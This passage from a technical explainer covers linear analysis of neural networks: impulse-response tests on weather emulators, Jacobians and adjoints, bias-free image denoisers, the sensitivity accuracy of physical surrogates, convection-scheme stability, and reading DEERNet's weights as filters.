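$$x(t+1) = N(x(t)) - \left[N(\bar{x}) - \bar{x}\right] + f$$

Here $f$ is an optional push that the experimenters add to the output. Without a push or an initial disturbance, the atmosphere stays at $\bar{x}$, so any change is a response to the test signal. In all four experiments, the local disturbance spread outwards from where it started. Hakim and Masanam had expected it to affect the whole globe immediately, because nothing in the training prevents that.

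The first experiment steadily warmed the air over a region of the tropics centred on 120°E by 0.1 °C per day. Classical theory predicts that low-level winds converge along the equator towards the heating, that a rotating circulation forms on its western side in each hemisphere, and that large waves travel to higher latitudes. All of these features appeared in the network's output over twenty days.

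In the other experiments, Hakim and Masanam disturbed only the initial state. To start a winter storm, they placed a trough of low pressure about five kilometres above the Pacific, east of Japan, and adjusted the other variables to the pattern that usually accompanies such a trough in the historical record. The initial disturbance faded to zero 2,000 kilometres away. A storm should then form at the surface, east of the trough, while further highs and lows develop downstream. The network produced the storm within two days, and by the fourth day the disturbance had reached western North America. In the average summer atmosphere, the storms were much weaker.

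They next kept the low pressure at that one height and removed every matching change in wind and temperature. This state is far out of balance, so air should start flowing into the low. The Earth's rotation should then turn the air until it circles the low, which takes several hours at 40°N. After one hour, the network's wind blew inwards at about 5 metres per second. After three hours, it had doubled in speed and turned clockwise, and after six it ran almost parallel to the contours of the low. These results come from separately trained versions of Pangu-Weather with steps of one, three and six hours, so they don't show how one network's wind changes over time.

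For the last experiment, Hakim and Masanam planted weak low-pressure systems in the tropical Atlantic in late summer. Theory and observation suggest that a hurricane needs a seed of at least a certain strength. In the network, seeds weaker than about 5 hectopascals didn't intensify, while stronger ones intensified rapidly. A linear operator could not have such a threshold. When they removed all the moisture from the air, even a strong seed died out.

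These results are good evidence that the network follows physical rules even on inputs unlike its training data, since no day in the record looks like a seasonal average with one storm in it. But Hakim and Masanam chose the experiments subjectively and judged most of the responses by their general shape. They didn't run a physics-based model on the same inputs.

*Applying the ACE2 Emulator to SST Green's Functions* (Wu, Rebassoo and colleagues, 2025) makes such a direct comparison for another version of ACE2. Wu and colleagues trained it on the output of a physics-based model, then gave both models the same test signals, patches of sea up to 2 °C warmer or cooler than normal, at 109 locations. They measured the balance between the energy that the Earth receives and the energy it loses to space. Using both warm and cool patches tests linearity, because a linear model gives opposite outputs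 for opposite inputs. This held approximately for tropical patches and less well further from the equator. The two models' sensitivity maps were broadly alike but differed significantly for some patches, especially in the subtropical northeast Pacific. Wu and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too little variety in sea temperature patterns, which would again be a problem of insufficient excitation.

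The patches are a form of impulse test. Because a single run of a chaotic system is weak evidence, Falasca (2025), in *Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators*, defines the impulse response as the average change over many runs after a small push to one variable. Convolving these responses with any other small forcing predicts that forcing's average effect. Falasca argues that climate emulators should be required to pass this test, because an emulator can reproduce the ordinary statistics of the climate and still respond wrongly to a push. Such tests are not yet standard practice, according to *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026).

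The size of the disturbance matters here as much as it did for the cubic rule. In physics-based weather models, very small disturbances grow faster than larger ones, which is the butterfly effect in its strict sense. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that in the 24-hour version of Pangu-Weather, disturbances grow at the same rate however small they are. The one-hour version shows something close to the butterfly effect, but its forecasts remain useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version. A network that responds correctly to a hurricane seed can therefore still respond incorrectly to a much smaller disturbance.

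To find out why weather networks lack the butterfly effect, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained twelve networks of identical design on a simplified chaotic system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables lacked the butterfly effect. Those trained on all the variables at short time steps had it, and their forecasts were about seven times worse. The researchers conclude that weather networks are accurate and lack the butterfly effect because their training data leave out small, fast motions. The networks learn how these motions affect the large scales, but their forecasts avoid the errors that grow from them.

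### Inserting observations into four weather models

Another kind of test signal corrects part of a forecast and lets the network compute the rest. In 1969 the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues proposed that a history of temperatures alone could determine the winds. Warm air takes up more room, so temperature determines the thickness of each layer of air. Differences in thickness tilt the surfaces of equal pressure. The tilt pushes air down the slope, and the Earth's rotation turns the moving air until it blows across the slope rather than down it. A weather network contains no explicit calculation of any of these steps.

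Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026), in *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, repeated Charney's experiment on GraphCast and three other networks: FourCastNet V2 from NVIDIA, Aurora from Microsoft, and Prithvi WxC from IBM and NASA. Each network ran freely for thirty days, long enough for its forecast to diverge from the real weather. For the next thirty days, the researchers replaced only its temperatures, every six hours, with values from a historical reconstruction. In separate runs they inserted winds instead. They measured the percentage by which each kind of insertion reduced the error in other variables, compared with a run without insertions.

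| Network | Fall in temperature error after inserting winds | Fall in east–west wind error at 2°N after inserting temperatures | Average over all pairs of variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prithvi WxC | 71.3% | 31% | 52.2% |
| Aurora | 68.9% | 52% | 46.2% |
| FourCastNet V2 | 55.4% | 6% | 42.6% |
| GraphCast | 27.7% | −8.5% (error rose) | 20.5% |

Realistic errors in the inserted temperatures changed the improvement in wind by at most 3.5 percentage points in the three networks tested with them. GraphCast was less robust. When Diggikar and colleagues inserted exact temperatures at all 37 of its levels, the winds it predicted near the South Pole reached almost 1,900 metres per second. Leaving out the 11 highest levels prevented this, but the cause remains uncertain.

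Each score comes from a single run that began on 1 February 2023, so small differences between networks mean little. GraphCast's error was also growing rapidly by day 40 without any insertions, which makes its low scores harder to interpret. More basically, certain temperature patterns usually occur with certain winds, so a simple statistical rule that guesses the wind from the temperature would also improve a forecast that no longer matches the actual weather. The turning effect of the Earth's rotation almost vanishes near the equator, so the link between temperature and wind should be weak there, yet Aurora's winds improve more at 2°N than at 60°N. Diggikar and colleagues take this to confirm Charney's conjecture, which covered all latitudes, but it could also mean that Aurora relies on a statistical association.

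### From responses to parts

Of the four tests for an explanation, test signals do best on predicting behaviour that the explanation wasn't fitted to. The theory of how wind adjusts to pressure is much older than Pangu-Weather, yet it predicts what the network does with a wildly unbalanced atmosphere. Whether the explanation reproduces the outputs depends on the size of the network. Identification can produce a complete formula for a small filter, but for Pangu-Weather it has produced only a few physical laws that hold for certain disturbances, which aren't enough to compute a forecast. Test signals can also help show why an operation suits its task if researchers can retrain the network on different data, as Hassanzadeh and colleagues did.

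Test signals reveal least about a network's internal parts, since many different interiors can produce the same responses. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, measured how misleading a good fit can be, using a simulated zebrafish larva whose 36 modelled neural units have known connections. They recorded the units' activity while the fish watched moving stripes, and a language model then wrote and improved hundreds of candidate programs to predict that activity. When the stripes moved in familiar ways, the best program's error was almost ten times smaller than that of standard forecasting methods, but its accuracy fell sharply on a new pattern of motion. The program also largely missed the links from the early visual units to the later ones, and included nonexistent links among the later ones.

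Lueckmann and colleagues then repeated the search with a list of which connections exist, but not their strengths. The error in the recovered connections fell more than thirtyfold, and the new program performed much better on the unfamiliar motion. Testing on a new kind of input had revealed the first program's failure, but the search found the right mechanism only with information about the wiring.

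Recording from inside a system doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) treated image networks of known design as if they were brains and tested which of several candidate networks best predicted their internal activations. The correct design usually won. But for some layers of ResNet18, which has no feedback connections, the best match was CORnet-S, which does. A neuroscientist who got the same result from a brain would have concluded that it had feedback connections.

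With an artificial network, we can also feed test signals directly into the interior. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) does this with the components of language models and finds that small signals have nearly additive effects, while the effects of larger ones depend more on the network's nonlinearity.

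## What does a linear approximation of a network reveal?

A network responds almost linearly to a small enough disturbance, however nonlinear the network is as a whole. This linear response is also an operator, and we can calculate it directly instead of estimating it from test signals because we know every weight.

### The Jacobian and the adjoint

The Jacobian of a network is a table of derivatives, with one entry for each pair of an output number and an input number:

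$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j}$$

Entry $(i, j)$ of the Jacobian gives the change in output $i$ per unit change in input $j$, for small changes. Column $j$ gives the response to a small impulse at input $j$, and row $i$ shows how strongly output $i$ depends on each input. The moving average has the same Jacobian for every signal, with weights 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 in each row. The Jacobian of a nonlinear network changes with the input.

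Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2)$$

$$y_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(h_1 + h_2), \qquad y_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(h_1 - h_2)$$

For the input 3, 1 the hidden units are 4 and 2, and the output is 3, 1. For the input 1, 3 the hidden units are 4 and 0, and the output is 2, 2. With positive inputs, this network leaves a falling pair unchanged and averages a rising pair. Its Jacobians at the two inputs are

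$$J(3,1) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J(1,3) = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}$$

These tables follow from the chain rule. We replace every nonlinear function by its slope at the current input (for these hidden units, 1 above zero and 0 otherwise) and multiply the layers together:

$$J = D_n W_n \cdots D_1 W_1$$

Each $W$ is a weight table and each $D$ a diagonal table of slopes. Automatic differentiation software does this multiplication, but it rarely writes out the whole table, which for Pangu-Weather would have about five quadrillion entries. It multiplies a single list of numbers through the layers, in one of two directions. Forward mode starts with a small disturbance $v$ at the input and returns $Jv$, the resulting change in every output. Reverse mode starts with a chosen combination of outputs $w$ and returns $J^{\mathsf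 T}w$, the sensitivity of that combination to every input. The transposed table $J^{\mathsf T}$ is called the adjoint. In the small network, tracing the second output back at the input (1, 3) gives sensitivities of ½ and ½, so the output depends equally on both inputs there. At (3, 1) the sensitivities are 0 and 1, so it depends only on the second input.

Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues (2025) explain in *Using Data Assimilation Tools to Dissect GraphDOP* that these calculations are equivalent to the tangent linear and adjoint models that weather centres use to correct the starting state of a forecast. The adjoint of a conventional simulator is laborious to build and maintain, but a network's adjoint takes almost no extra work because training already needs the backward pass to adjust the weights. *Implementation of tangent linear and adjoint models for neural networks* (2026) uses this to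 fit a network that calculates the drag from small atmospheric waves into the China Meteorological Administration's global forecast system.

A Fourier transform turns a row of the Jacobian into a transfer function. In an early example, *Diagnosing Convolutional Neural Networks using their Spectral Response*, Stamatescu and McDonnell (2018) ran an image through a convolutional network, traced one output back to the pixels, and took the Fourier transform of the resulting map. Their demonstration network blurred the image and then set negative values to zero. For an output pixel above zero, they recovered the blur's transfer function. For a pixel that had been set to zero, the transfer function was zero at every frequency because small changes to the image had no effect on that pixel.

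Stamatescu and McDonnell then compared 18 image classifiers, using an image that was blank apart from one bright pixel. The most accurate classifiers tended to scale their most favoured frequency by a factor of more than about 0.1, and the least accurate by less. But they could not find a simple way to describe the shape of the spectra, and further experiments with smaller networks convinced them that the size of this factor is not a reliable guide to accuracy. Classifiers are also awkward to analyse this way because they output a list of probabilities rather than a signal.

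### Denoisers that make a new filter for every image

In the literature on denoising, $x$ is the clean image and $y$ the noisy one, so $y$ is now the network's input and $f(y)$ its output. Most networks add a constant at each unit. If their nonlinear functions are the kind that sets negative values to zero, their output is

$$f(y) = A(y)\,y + b(y)$$

where $A(y)$ is the Jacobian at $y$ and $b(y)$ is the combined effect of the constants. Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, found that $b(y)$ is small at the noise levels used in training. At higher levels it grows explosively and the denoising fails.

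Mohan and colleagues therefore removed all the constants. Doubling the input of such a network doubles the value of every unit, and since no unit changes sign, the output doubles too. The output is then exactly $A(y)\,y$. The small network above has no constants, and at the input 1, 3 each row of its Jacobian gives ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2, which matches its output. Removing the constants also fixed the failure at high noise. They trained networks on noise with a standard deviation of at most 10, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, and tested them at 90. The ordinary network did badly, while the version without constants matched the best methods. They got similar results with four network designs, and *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) applies the same principle to a more modern design.

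Each row of $A(y)$ contains the weights with which the network combines the noisy pixels to produce one clean pixel, so the row is a filter adapted to that part of that image. The weights in a row add up to one, although some are negative. In an even region such as a sky, the filter averages over a wide area. Next to an edge, it averages along one side and avoids pixels from the other. The filters widen as noise increases. The classical Wiener filter also widens, but it uses the same weights everywhere and so blurs edges.

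The exactness of the formula $A(y)\,y$ does little to recommend it, because the matrix $f(y)\,y^{\mathsf T}/\lVert y\rVert^2$ also turns $y$ into $f(y)$ exactly, for any network, without revealing how the network works. The Jacobian is more useful because it also predicts how the output changes when we change the image slightly. Although the Jacobian differs from image to image, its rows follow a pattern that people can describe, which is to average widely without crossing edges.

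Singular vectors describe the whole table rather than one pixel at a time. Any table of numbers can be written as

$$A = \sum_k s_k\, u_k v_k^{\mathsf T}$$

For each $k$, the operator measures how much of the pattern $v_k$ the image contains, multiplies that amount by the singular value $s_k$, and adds that much of the pattern $u_k$ to the output. For the small network at the input (1, 3), the pattern with singular value 1 has two equal numbers and the pattern with singular value 0 has two opposite numbers, so the operator keeps the average of the two inputs and removes their difference.

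Mohan and colleagues found that most singular values were close to zero for image patches of 40 by 40 pixels, which have 1,600 dimensions. For the remaining singular values, the input and output patterns were nearly the same, so the network approximately keeps a small set of patterns and deletes everything else. The patterns it keeps resemble features of the clean image, such as edges, and the ones it deletes look like noise. Combining the patterns it keeps can reproduce almost all of the clean image.

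The sum $d = \sum_k s_k^2$ is effectively the number of noise dimensions that the network lets through. If the network preserves the clean image and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the squared error is about $\sigma^2 d$. Mohan and colleagues found that $d$ falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sigma$, so the squared error should be proportional to $\sigma$. Doubling $\sigma$ should therefore double the squared error, whereas a denoiser that always kept the same patterns would have four times the squared error. The networks' measured performance agrees with this, so the local analysis accounts for a regularity in their overall behaviour.

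### Why these filters?

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, connect the filters to the task. The best possible denoiser, in the sense of least squared error, has the Jacobian

$$J(y) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathrm{Cov}[x \mid y]$$

The covariance on the right describes how the clean image could still vary, given the noisy one. Suppose the signal $x$ is a single number with mean zero and variance 4, the noise has variance 1, and both are Gaussian. The best estimate of $x$ is $0.8y$, and the remaining variance of $x$ given $y$ is 0.8. If the noise variance rises to 4, the best estimate is $0.5y$ and the remaining variance is 2. In both cases, the coefficient of $y$ equals the remaining variance divided by the noise variance. A good denoiser should therefore preserve the patterns that differ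 a lot between plausible clean images and shrink those that hardly differ.

For networks trained on 100,000 photographs of faces, the preserved patterns are oscillations that follow the contours of the face and fill its smooth regions. The finer an oscillation is, the more the network shrinks it. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call these oscillations a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis. Two networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 faces computed almost the same function, so the patterns do not come from particular photographs.

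The oscillating patterns could still come from the design of the network rather than from the images. To test this, Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained denoisers on artificial images for which they knew more about the ideal operator. In one set, smooth regions met along smooth contours. Mathematicians have shown that oscillating patterns of this kind are nearly optimal for such images, and the networks were nearly optimal too. Another set contained only disks, which varied in position, size, brightness and background brightness. These images can change in only five ways, so at low noise the ideal Jacobian keeps five patterns. The trained network kept those five but also kept extra oscillations around the disk and across the background, which let noise through. In a third set, the researchers shuffled the pixels of every face in the same way. This loses no information, but the network's performance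 fell substantially.

The filters oscillate partly because oscillations suit photographs, and partly because convolutional networks tend to produce them whether or not they suit the images. *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers* (2024) describes how to extract the same patterns from transformers, the design behind most language models. According to *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025), transformers do not appear to share convolutional networks' preference for oscillations.

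Image generators also contain denoisers, which they apply repeatedly to turn random noise into a picture. *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (Graikos, Jojic and Samaras, 2026) compares three such generators. The ten largest eigenvalues of the Jacobian, which measure how strongly the denoiser responds along its main patterns, ranked the generators correctly by picture quality, whereas denoising error did not identify the best one. Graikos and colleagues then changed the training to strengthen these responses, and the pictures improved. Two denoisers can therefore have similar average error but respond differently to small changes in their input.

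### Accurate forecasts with the wrong sensitivities

The same thing can happen in physical surrogates, where we can check the responses against known equations. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (*Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, 2026) simulated a thin slice of fluid, hot at the bottom and cold at the top, so that plumes rise and sink. They trained four surrogates on 50 simulations, with the same loss function and training schedule, and tested them on 20 more. FNO and AFNO use Fourier transforms, while Swin Transformer and IFactFormer-RB use attention, in which each grid point draws on others with weights that depend on the input.

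All four surrogates forecast well, with an average error over 100 steps below about 12% of the size of the flow, and below 6% for the best one. Chen and colleagues then chose a small box in the fluid and asked how its average temperature at step 20 depends on the temperature and velocity everywhere at earlier times. They traced this quantity back through each surrogate and compared the resulting map with the one from the simulator's adjoint, using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two maps have the same pattern, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. They also measured the size of the difference between the maps as a fraction of the size of the simulator's map.

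| Surrogate | Rank by forecast accuracy | Cosine similarity to the true sensitivities | Relative error of the sensitivities |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | about 0.8 | about 0.6 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | about 0.3 | about 2 |
| AFNO | 3 | about 0.5 | about 1.4 |
| FNO | 4 | about 0.3 | about 2 |

Three of the four surrogates had a relative error above 1, which is the error of a blank map that shows no sensitivity anywhere. In the example Chen and colleagues show, the true sensitivity to early temperatures is a long band along the side of a plume that later drifts into the box. The sensitivity map from Swin Transformer, the second-best forecaster, has scattered positive and negative patches instead.

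These maps describe the surrogates correctly. When Chen and colleagues made small but finite changes to the starting state, each surrogate's forecast changed as its sensitivities predicted, but differently from the real simulation's. Forecasters often run a model from many slightly different starting states to see how uncertain the forecast is, and a surrogate with the wrong sensitivities will give the wrong spread of forecasts.

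A network can predict well but respond badly to changes in its inputs. One reason is that training penalises errors in the output and constrains the derivatives only indirectly. Suppose a network's output is wrong by $0.001\sin(1000x)$. The error is never larger than 0.001, but its slope is $\cos(1000x)$, which ranges from −1 to 1. If the true slope is 0.5, the network's slope can have the wrong sign. Another reason is insufficient excitation, which means that the training data may not separate the effects of two inputs, as with carbon dioxide and sea temperature in the climate record. Chen and colleagues suspect that the designs of the four networks explain why some fared better than others, but they have not tested this by changing one design feature at a time.

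A network's sensitivities can be most accurate where its forecasts are less accurate. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz system, three equations whose solution circles around one of two lobes and occasionally crosses to the other. The network explained 99.99% of the variance in its test data. Its sensitivities were closer to the exact ones in the region where trajectories cross between lobes than on the lobes themselves, although its forecasts were somewhat worse in the crossing region. Higgs and colleagues argue that a network must get the sensitivities right to forecast at all where small differences grow quickly, but that many wrong sensitivities don't harm its forecasts where small differences don't grow quickly.

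### The sensitivities of weather models

Nobody has the true adjoint of the real atmosphere, so researchers compare a network with a physics-based model or with what meteorologists expect. Higgs and colleagues review several such studies. In one, Tian and colleagues compared GraphCast with a conventional model called MPAS-A. GraphCast was too sensitive to conditions at the place where they disturbed it and lacked the expected sensitivity to conditions upstream. It also exaggerated the influence of moisture about tenfold. The sensitivities of NeuralGCM, which combines a conventional simulator of the flow with learned components, were noisy from one height to the next. *Assimilating Observed Surface Pressure into ML Weather Prediction Models* (2024) also notes that the tangent linear and adjoint versions of both models behave unphysically, especially in vertical cross-sections.

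Chen and colleagues object that the two models in such comparisons may have different variables and resolutions, so a mismatch need not mean that the network learned the wrong physics. Their own study avoids this problem by using the same simulator to generate the training data and compute the adjoint, but it covers a flow far simpler than the atmosphere.

Other results are more favourable. Baño-Medina and colleagues found that the strength of storm Xynthia's winds depended on the same narrow filament of moist air in both a network and a physics-based model. Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast's sensitivities to adjust the starting state of its forecasts, which reduced the error after ten days by 86%. Higgs and colleagues take this to mean that sensitivities can reveal errors in the historical reconstruction that supplies the starting states. But the adjustments might also compensate for errors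 in GraphCast itself, so the improvement shows that the sensitivities are accurate for GraphCast, but not necessarily for the atmosphere.

GraphDOP, a forecasting model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, learns directly from satellite and ground observations, without any physics-based reconstruction of the weather. Laloyaux and colleagues traced its 12-hour temperature forecast for Kerguelen, a remote island in the southern Indian Ocean, back to satellite readings. The forecast's sensitivities to these readings were small early in training, but by the end they formed a clear pattern, with the largest values to the west, where the prevailing wind comes from. For forecasts of air pressure over Ireland during a storm in November 2022, the most important readings came from slightly west of Ireland at 24 hours, and from further west, around the approaching low-pressure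 systems, at 48 and 72 hours.

This is what a model that moves weather along with the wind should do. But the test is fairly lenient, because a crude statistical rule that weather arrives from the west would also pass. Laloyaux and colleagues had no reference adjoint to check the details against. In the convection study, AFNO's result also covered roughly the right region, but its cosine similarity was only 0.5.

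### When a network feeds back into a simulator

Wrong sensitivities do the most damage when a network runs inside a simulator, because the network and the simulator each alter the other's next input. Suppose the simulator's own equations multiply a small error by 0.95 at every step, and the network should add back 0.03 times the error. The error is then multiplied by 0.98 at each step and halves in about 34 steps. If the network adds 0.08 times the error instead, the factor is 1.03, so the error doubles in about 23 steps and grows a thousandfold in about 234. The mistake is easy to miss when the network is tested by itself on recorded data, because its output is wrong by only 0.05 times an already small quantity.

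With more variables, disturbances can grow through a loop that neither part contains alone. Say the simulator keeps 90% of each of two disturbances, $p$ and $q$, and also adds half of $q$ to $p$. By itself, it eventually damps out both. Now let a network add a tenth of $p$ to $q$:

$$p_{\text{new}} = 0.9p + 0.5q, \qquad q_{\text{new}} = 0.1p + 0.9q$$

The growth factor is the largest eigenvalue of this combined system, $0.9 + \sqrt{0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 1.12$, so disturbances double about every six steps. We can find this growth only by combining the network's Jacobian with the simulator's.

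In *Interpreting and Stabilizing Machine-Learning Parametrizations of Convection*, Brenowitz, Beucler and colleagues (2020) used linear approximations to study networks that stand in for storm clouds, which are too small for a climate model's grid. Each network takes the temperature and humidity at every height in a column of air and returns the rates at which the clouds heat and moisten the air at each height. Some of these networks were accurate on recorded data but made the climate model crash within days.

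The researchers suspected gravity waves, in which air bobs up and down because of its buoyancy. They took each network's Jacobian, which climate scientists call a linear response function, and inserted it into simplified equations for such waves:

$$\frac{\partial q}{\partial t} = -\bar q_z\, w + Q_2, \qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial t} = -\bar s_z\, w + Q_1$$

Here $q$ and $s$ are small disturbances in humidity and in the energy of the air, $w$ is its vertical speed, and $\bar q_z$ and $\bar s_z$ are the rates at which average humidity and energy change with height. The network's Jacobian supplies the extra heating $Q_1$ and moistening $Q_2$. A third equation describes how buoyant air accelerates upwards. Together, the equations describe a feedback in which rising air changes the temperature and humidity, the network outputs heating in response, and the heating drives more air upwards.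 For each wavelength, the eigenvalues of the combined equations give the speed of every possible wave and whether it grows or fades.

Brenowitz and colleagues' criterion is that a network will destabilise the coarse climate model if it supports growing waves that travel faster than 5 metres per second. Growing disturbances that stay in place do not cause a crash. They first applied the criterion to a network trained on a detailed simulation of the tropics. This network had crashed the climate model after six days when given all its inputs, but an earlier study had made it stable by withholding temperature and humidity in the upper atmosphere. Brenowitz and colleagues imitated this by setting the corresponding entries of the Jacobian to zero.

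| Upper-atmosphere inputs | Fastest growing wave | Coupled simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature and humidity | 50 m/s | Crashed |
| Humidity only | 50 m/s | Not tested |
| Temperature only | 100 m/s | Not tested |
| Neither | 1 m/s | Stable |

The harm from these inputs has a plausible physical explanation. Storms carry moisture high into the atmosphere, so high-altitude moisture coincides with heavy rain in the training data. A network can wrongly learn that the moisture causes the rain, and then a chance disturbance in the moisture sets off a storm. But the researchers already knew which version of the network crashed, so the table shows only that the criterion is consistent with that result.

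A harder test used a second pair of networks, which had learned from a climate model with small cloud simulations embedded in its grid. One ran stably for years in the climate model, and the other always crashed within about two weeks. At first the method failed, predicting growing waves faster than 300 metres per second even for the stable network. The Jacobians were very noisy because the networks responded erratically to tiny changes in their inputs. The researchers therefore varied the inputs at random and averaged the resulting Jacobians. With variations of 1%, the unstable network had many growing waves with speeds between 5 and 20 metres per second, while the stable one had only a few slowly growing disturbances.

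The averaged analysis also led to a new prediction that larger variations would weaken the dangerous waves and that most of them would disappear at around 16%. To test this, Brenowitz and colleagues ran the climate model with the average of 128 network predictions, each from randomly varied inputs, in place of a single prediction. They tried five sizes of variation, with four starting states for each. With variations of up to 15%, no simulation lasted longer than 21 days. At 20%, the simulations lasted much longer. The biggest improvement came between 15% and 20%, close to the predicted 16%.

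It is impressive that such a simple calculation could predict this, because the wave equations leave out the Earth's rotation, which matters a great deal outside the tropics, where these crashes begin. But the test covered only one unstable network, linearised at a state taken from a simulation that had crashed, and the researchers describe the method as having "some skill". The linear analysis also explains only how the instability starts. They think the growing waves then push the model towards conditions absent from the training data, where the network's errors become enormous and cause the crash.

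Not every network of this kind is unstable. *Stable Emulation of an Entire Suite of Model Physics* (2021) reports that a network replaced all the small-scale physics in the US Global Forecast System and gave realistic medium-range forecasts from 24 starting dates. But such forecasts cover days rather than years, so a slowly growing wave could have gone unnoticed.

### What the Jacobian leaves out

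A Jacobian describes a network near one input, and the network's Jacobian at another input may be very different. The small network at the start of this section averages the pair 2.9, 3 but leaves the pair 3, 2.9 unchanged. Mohan and colleagues warn that their analysis is very local for this reason, since a slight change to an image switches some units on or off, which changes the filters. A Jacobian is also linear, so it cannot represent the threshold that Hakim and Masanam found for hurricane seeds.

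Averaging the slope over many inputs helps, as it did for the convection networks, but the average depends on the choice of inputs, just as the best linear approximation does. For Gaussian inputs, the average slope always equals the slope of the best linear approximation. For example, the cubic rule $y = u + 0.1u^3$ has slope $1 + 0.3u^2$, which averages 1.3 over Gaussian noise with variance 1, and fitting a linear model gives the same gain.

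The Jacobian also doesn't show how a network arrives at its response. Whenever $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$ and both are positive, the small network returns its input unchanged. It computes a sum and a difference and then recombines them, but a network that copied its input directly would have the same Jacobian. Automatic differentiation can give us the Jacobian of each layer, but we would still have to recognise that the first layer computes a sum and a difference.

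## When can the weights be read as filters and transforms?

A network's Jacobian changes with the input, but its weights stay fixed once training ends. Each weight table is itself a linear operator, so we might hope to read it like the moving average, by finding which patterns it keeps and which it deletes. But the hidden units in DEERNet, the network that recovers distances between magnetic tags, are in no particular order, so Amey and colleagues had to sort them before recognising anything.

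### Distances from an oscillation

Each tag carries an unpaired electron, which behaves like a tiny magnet. According to *Deep neural network processing of DEER data*, the energy of the interaction between two such electrons is proportional to the inverse cube of their distance. This energy sets the frequency of the recorded oscillation, so tags twice as far apart oscillate eight times more slowly. A sample contains a huge number of molecules in slightly different shapes, and the recording is the sum of their signals:

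$$\Gamma(t) = \int p(r)\,\gamma(r,t)\,dr$$

Here $\gamma(r,t)$ is the signal from tags at distance $r$, which physicists can calculate, and $p(r)$ is how common that distance is. Finding $p$ from $\Gamma$ is the ill-posed problem described earlier. Suppose a fine ripple of size 1 in $p$ changes the recording by only 0.001. A solver that fits noise of size 0.01 could then add a false ripple of size 10 to its answer. Practical solvers therefore suppress fine ripples, which is called regularisation.

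Amey and colleagues trained their networks on 100,000 simulated recordings with realistic noise and background. After about ten minutes of training, the networks matched the best conventional solver, although nobody had specified a regularisation method. DEERNet is now a practical tool, and Russell, Cura and Lovett (2022) cover it in *DEER Data Analysis Software*, their guide for researchers who analyse such recordings.

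The simplest DEERNet has two layers:

$$y = F_2 W_2 F_1 W_1 x$$

The input $x$ has 256 time points and the output $y$ has 256 distances, and 80 hidden units between them are enough. $F_1$ is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function, and $F_2$ keeps the output positive.

### Putting the hidden units in order

The columns of $W_1$ follow time and the rows of $W_2$ follow distance. The hidden units have no natural order, because training starts from random weights and favors no order. If we swap two hidden units, along with the two columns of $W_2$ that receive their signals, the output stays the same.

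Amey and colleagues looked for an order of the hidden units in which the hidden signals are smooth. Suppose four hidden units have the values 0, 3, 1, 2. The differences between neighbouring values are 3, −2 and 1, and the changes from one difference to the next are −5 and 3, whose squares add up to 34. In the smoother order 0, 1, 2, 3, that sum is zero. One signal is easy to smooth, so the requirement is meaningful only if the same order smooths the signals from all the training recordings.

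The method, which they call descrambling, also allows mixtures of units. It inserts a rotation $P$ of the activation space, together with its inverse:

$$y = F_2 W_2 F_1 P^{-1} P\, W_1 x$$

Since $P^{-1}P$ does nothing, the network computes the same function as before, but we can now look at $PW_1$ instead of $W_1$. They chose the $P$ that minimises

$$\lVert D P W_1 X \rVert^2$$

where $X$ contains all the training inputs and $D$ takes the second derivative along the list of hidden signals. Without a restriction to rotations, the best choice would be $P = 0$, which makes every signal perfectly smooth and erases it.

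### What the two layers appear to do

The raw table $W_1$ looked like noise, but $PW_1$ showed a pattern of interlocking waves. Amey and colleagues rewrote the table in terms of frequencies to interpret the waves, as $\Phi P W_1 \Phi^{-1}$, where $\Phi$ is the Fourier transform. Each column of the new table shows the output frequencies that result from one input frequency.

Amey and colleagues found that the first layer removes high frequencies, which are mostly noise. It also has a notch at zero frequency, which removes the background by deleting the part of the signal that doesn't oscillate. Between these limits, it moves each frequency to roughly its cube root. This may be because tags 6, 3 and 2 nanometres apart have frequencies in the ratio 1 : 8 : 27, and the cube roots of these are evenly spaced, at 1 : 2 : 3. Amey and colleagues call all three operations linear filters, but the last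 one can't be time-invariant, because it changes the frequency of an oscillation.

For the second layer, they chose a rotation that smooths both the signals arriving from the hidden units and the weights that receive them. The resulting table turns fast oscillations into short distances and slow ones into long distances. They then used singular vectors, as Mohan and colleagues did for image denoisers, to list the patterns that the layer responds to and the patterns that it produces. The input patterns were slightly distorted sine waves. The output patterns resembled Chebyshev polynomials, which satisfy

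$$T_n(\cos\theta) = \cos n\theta$$

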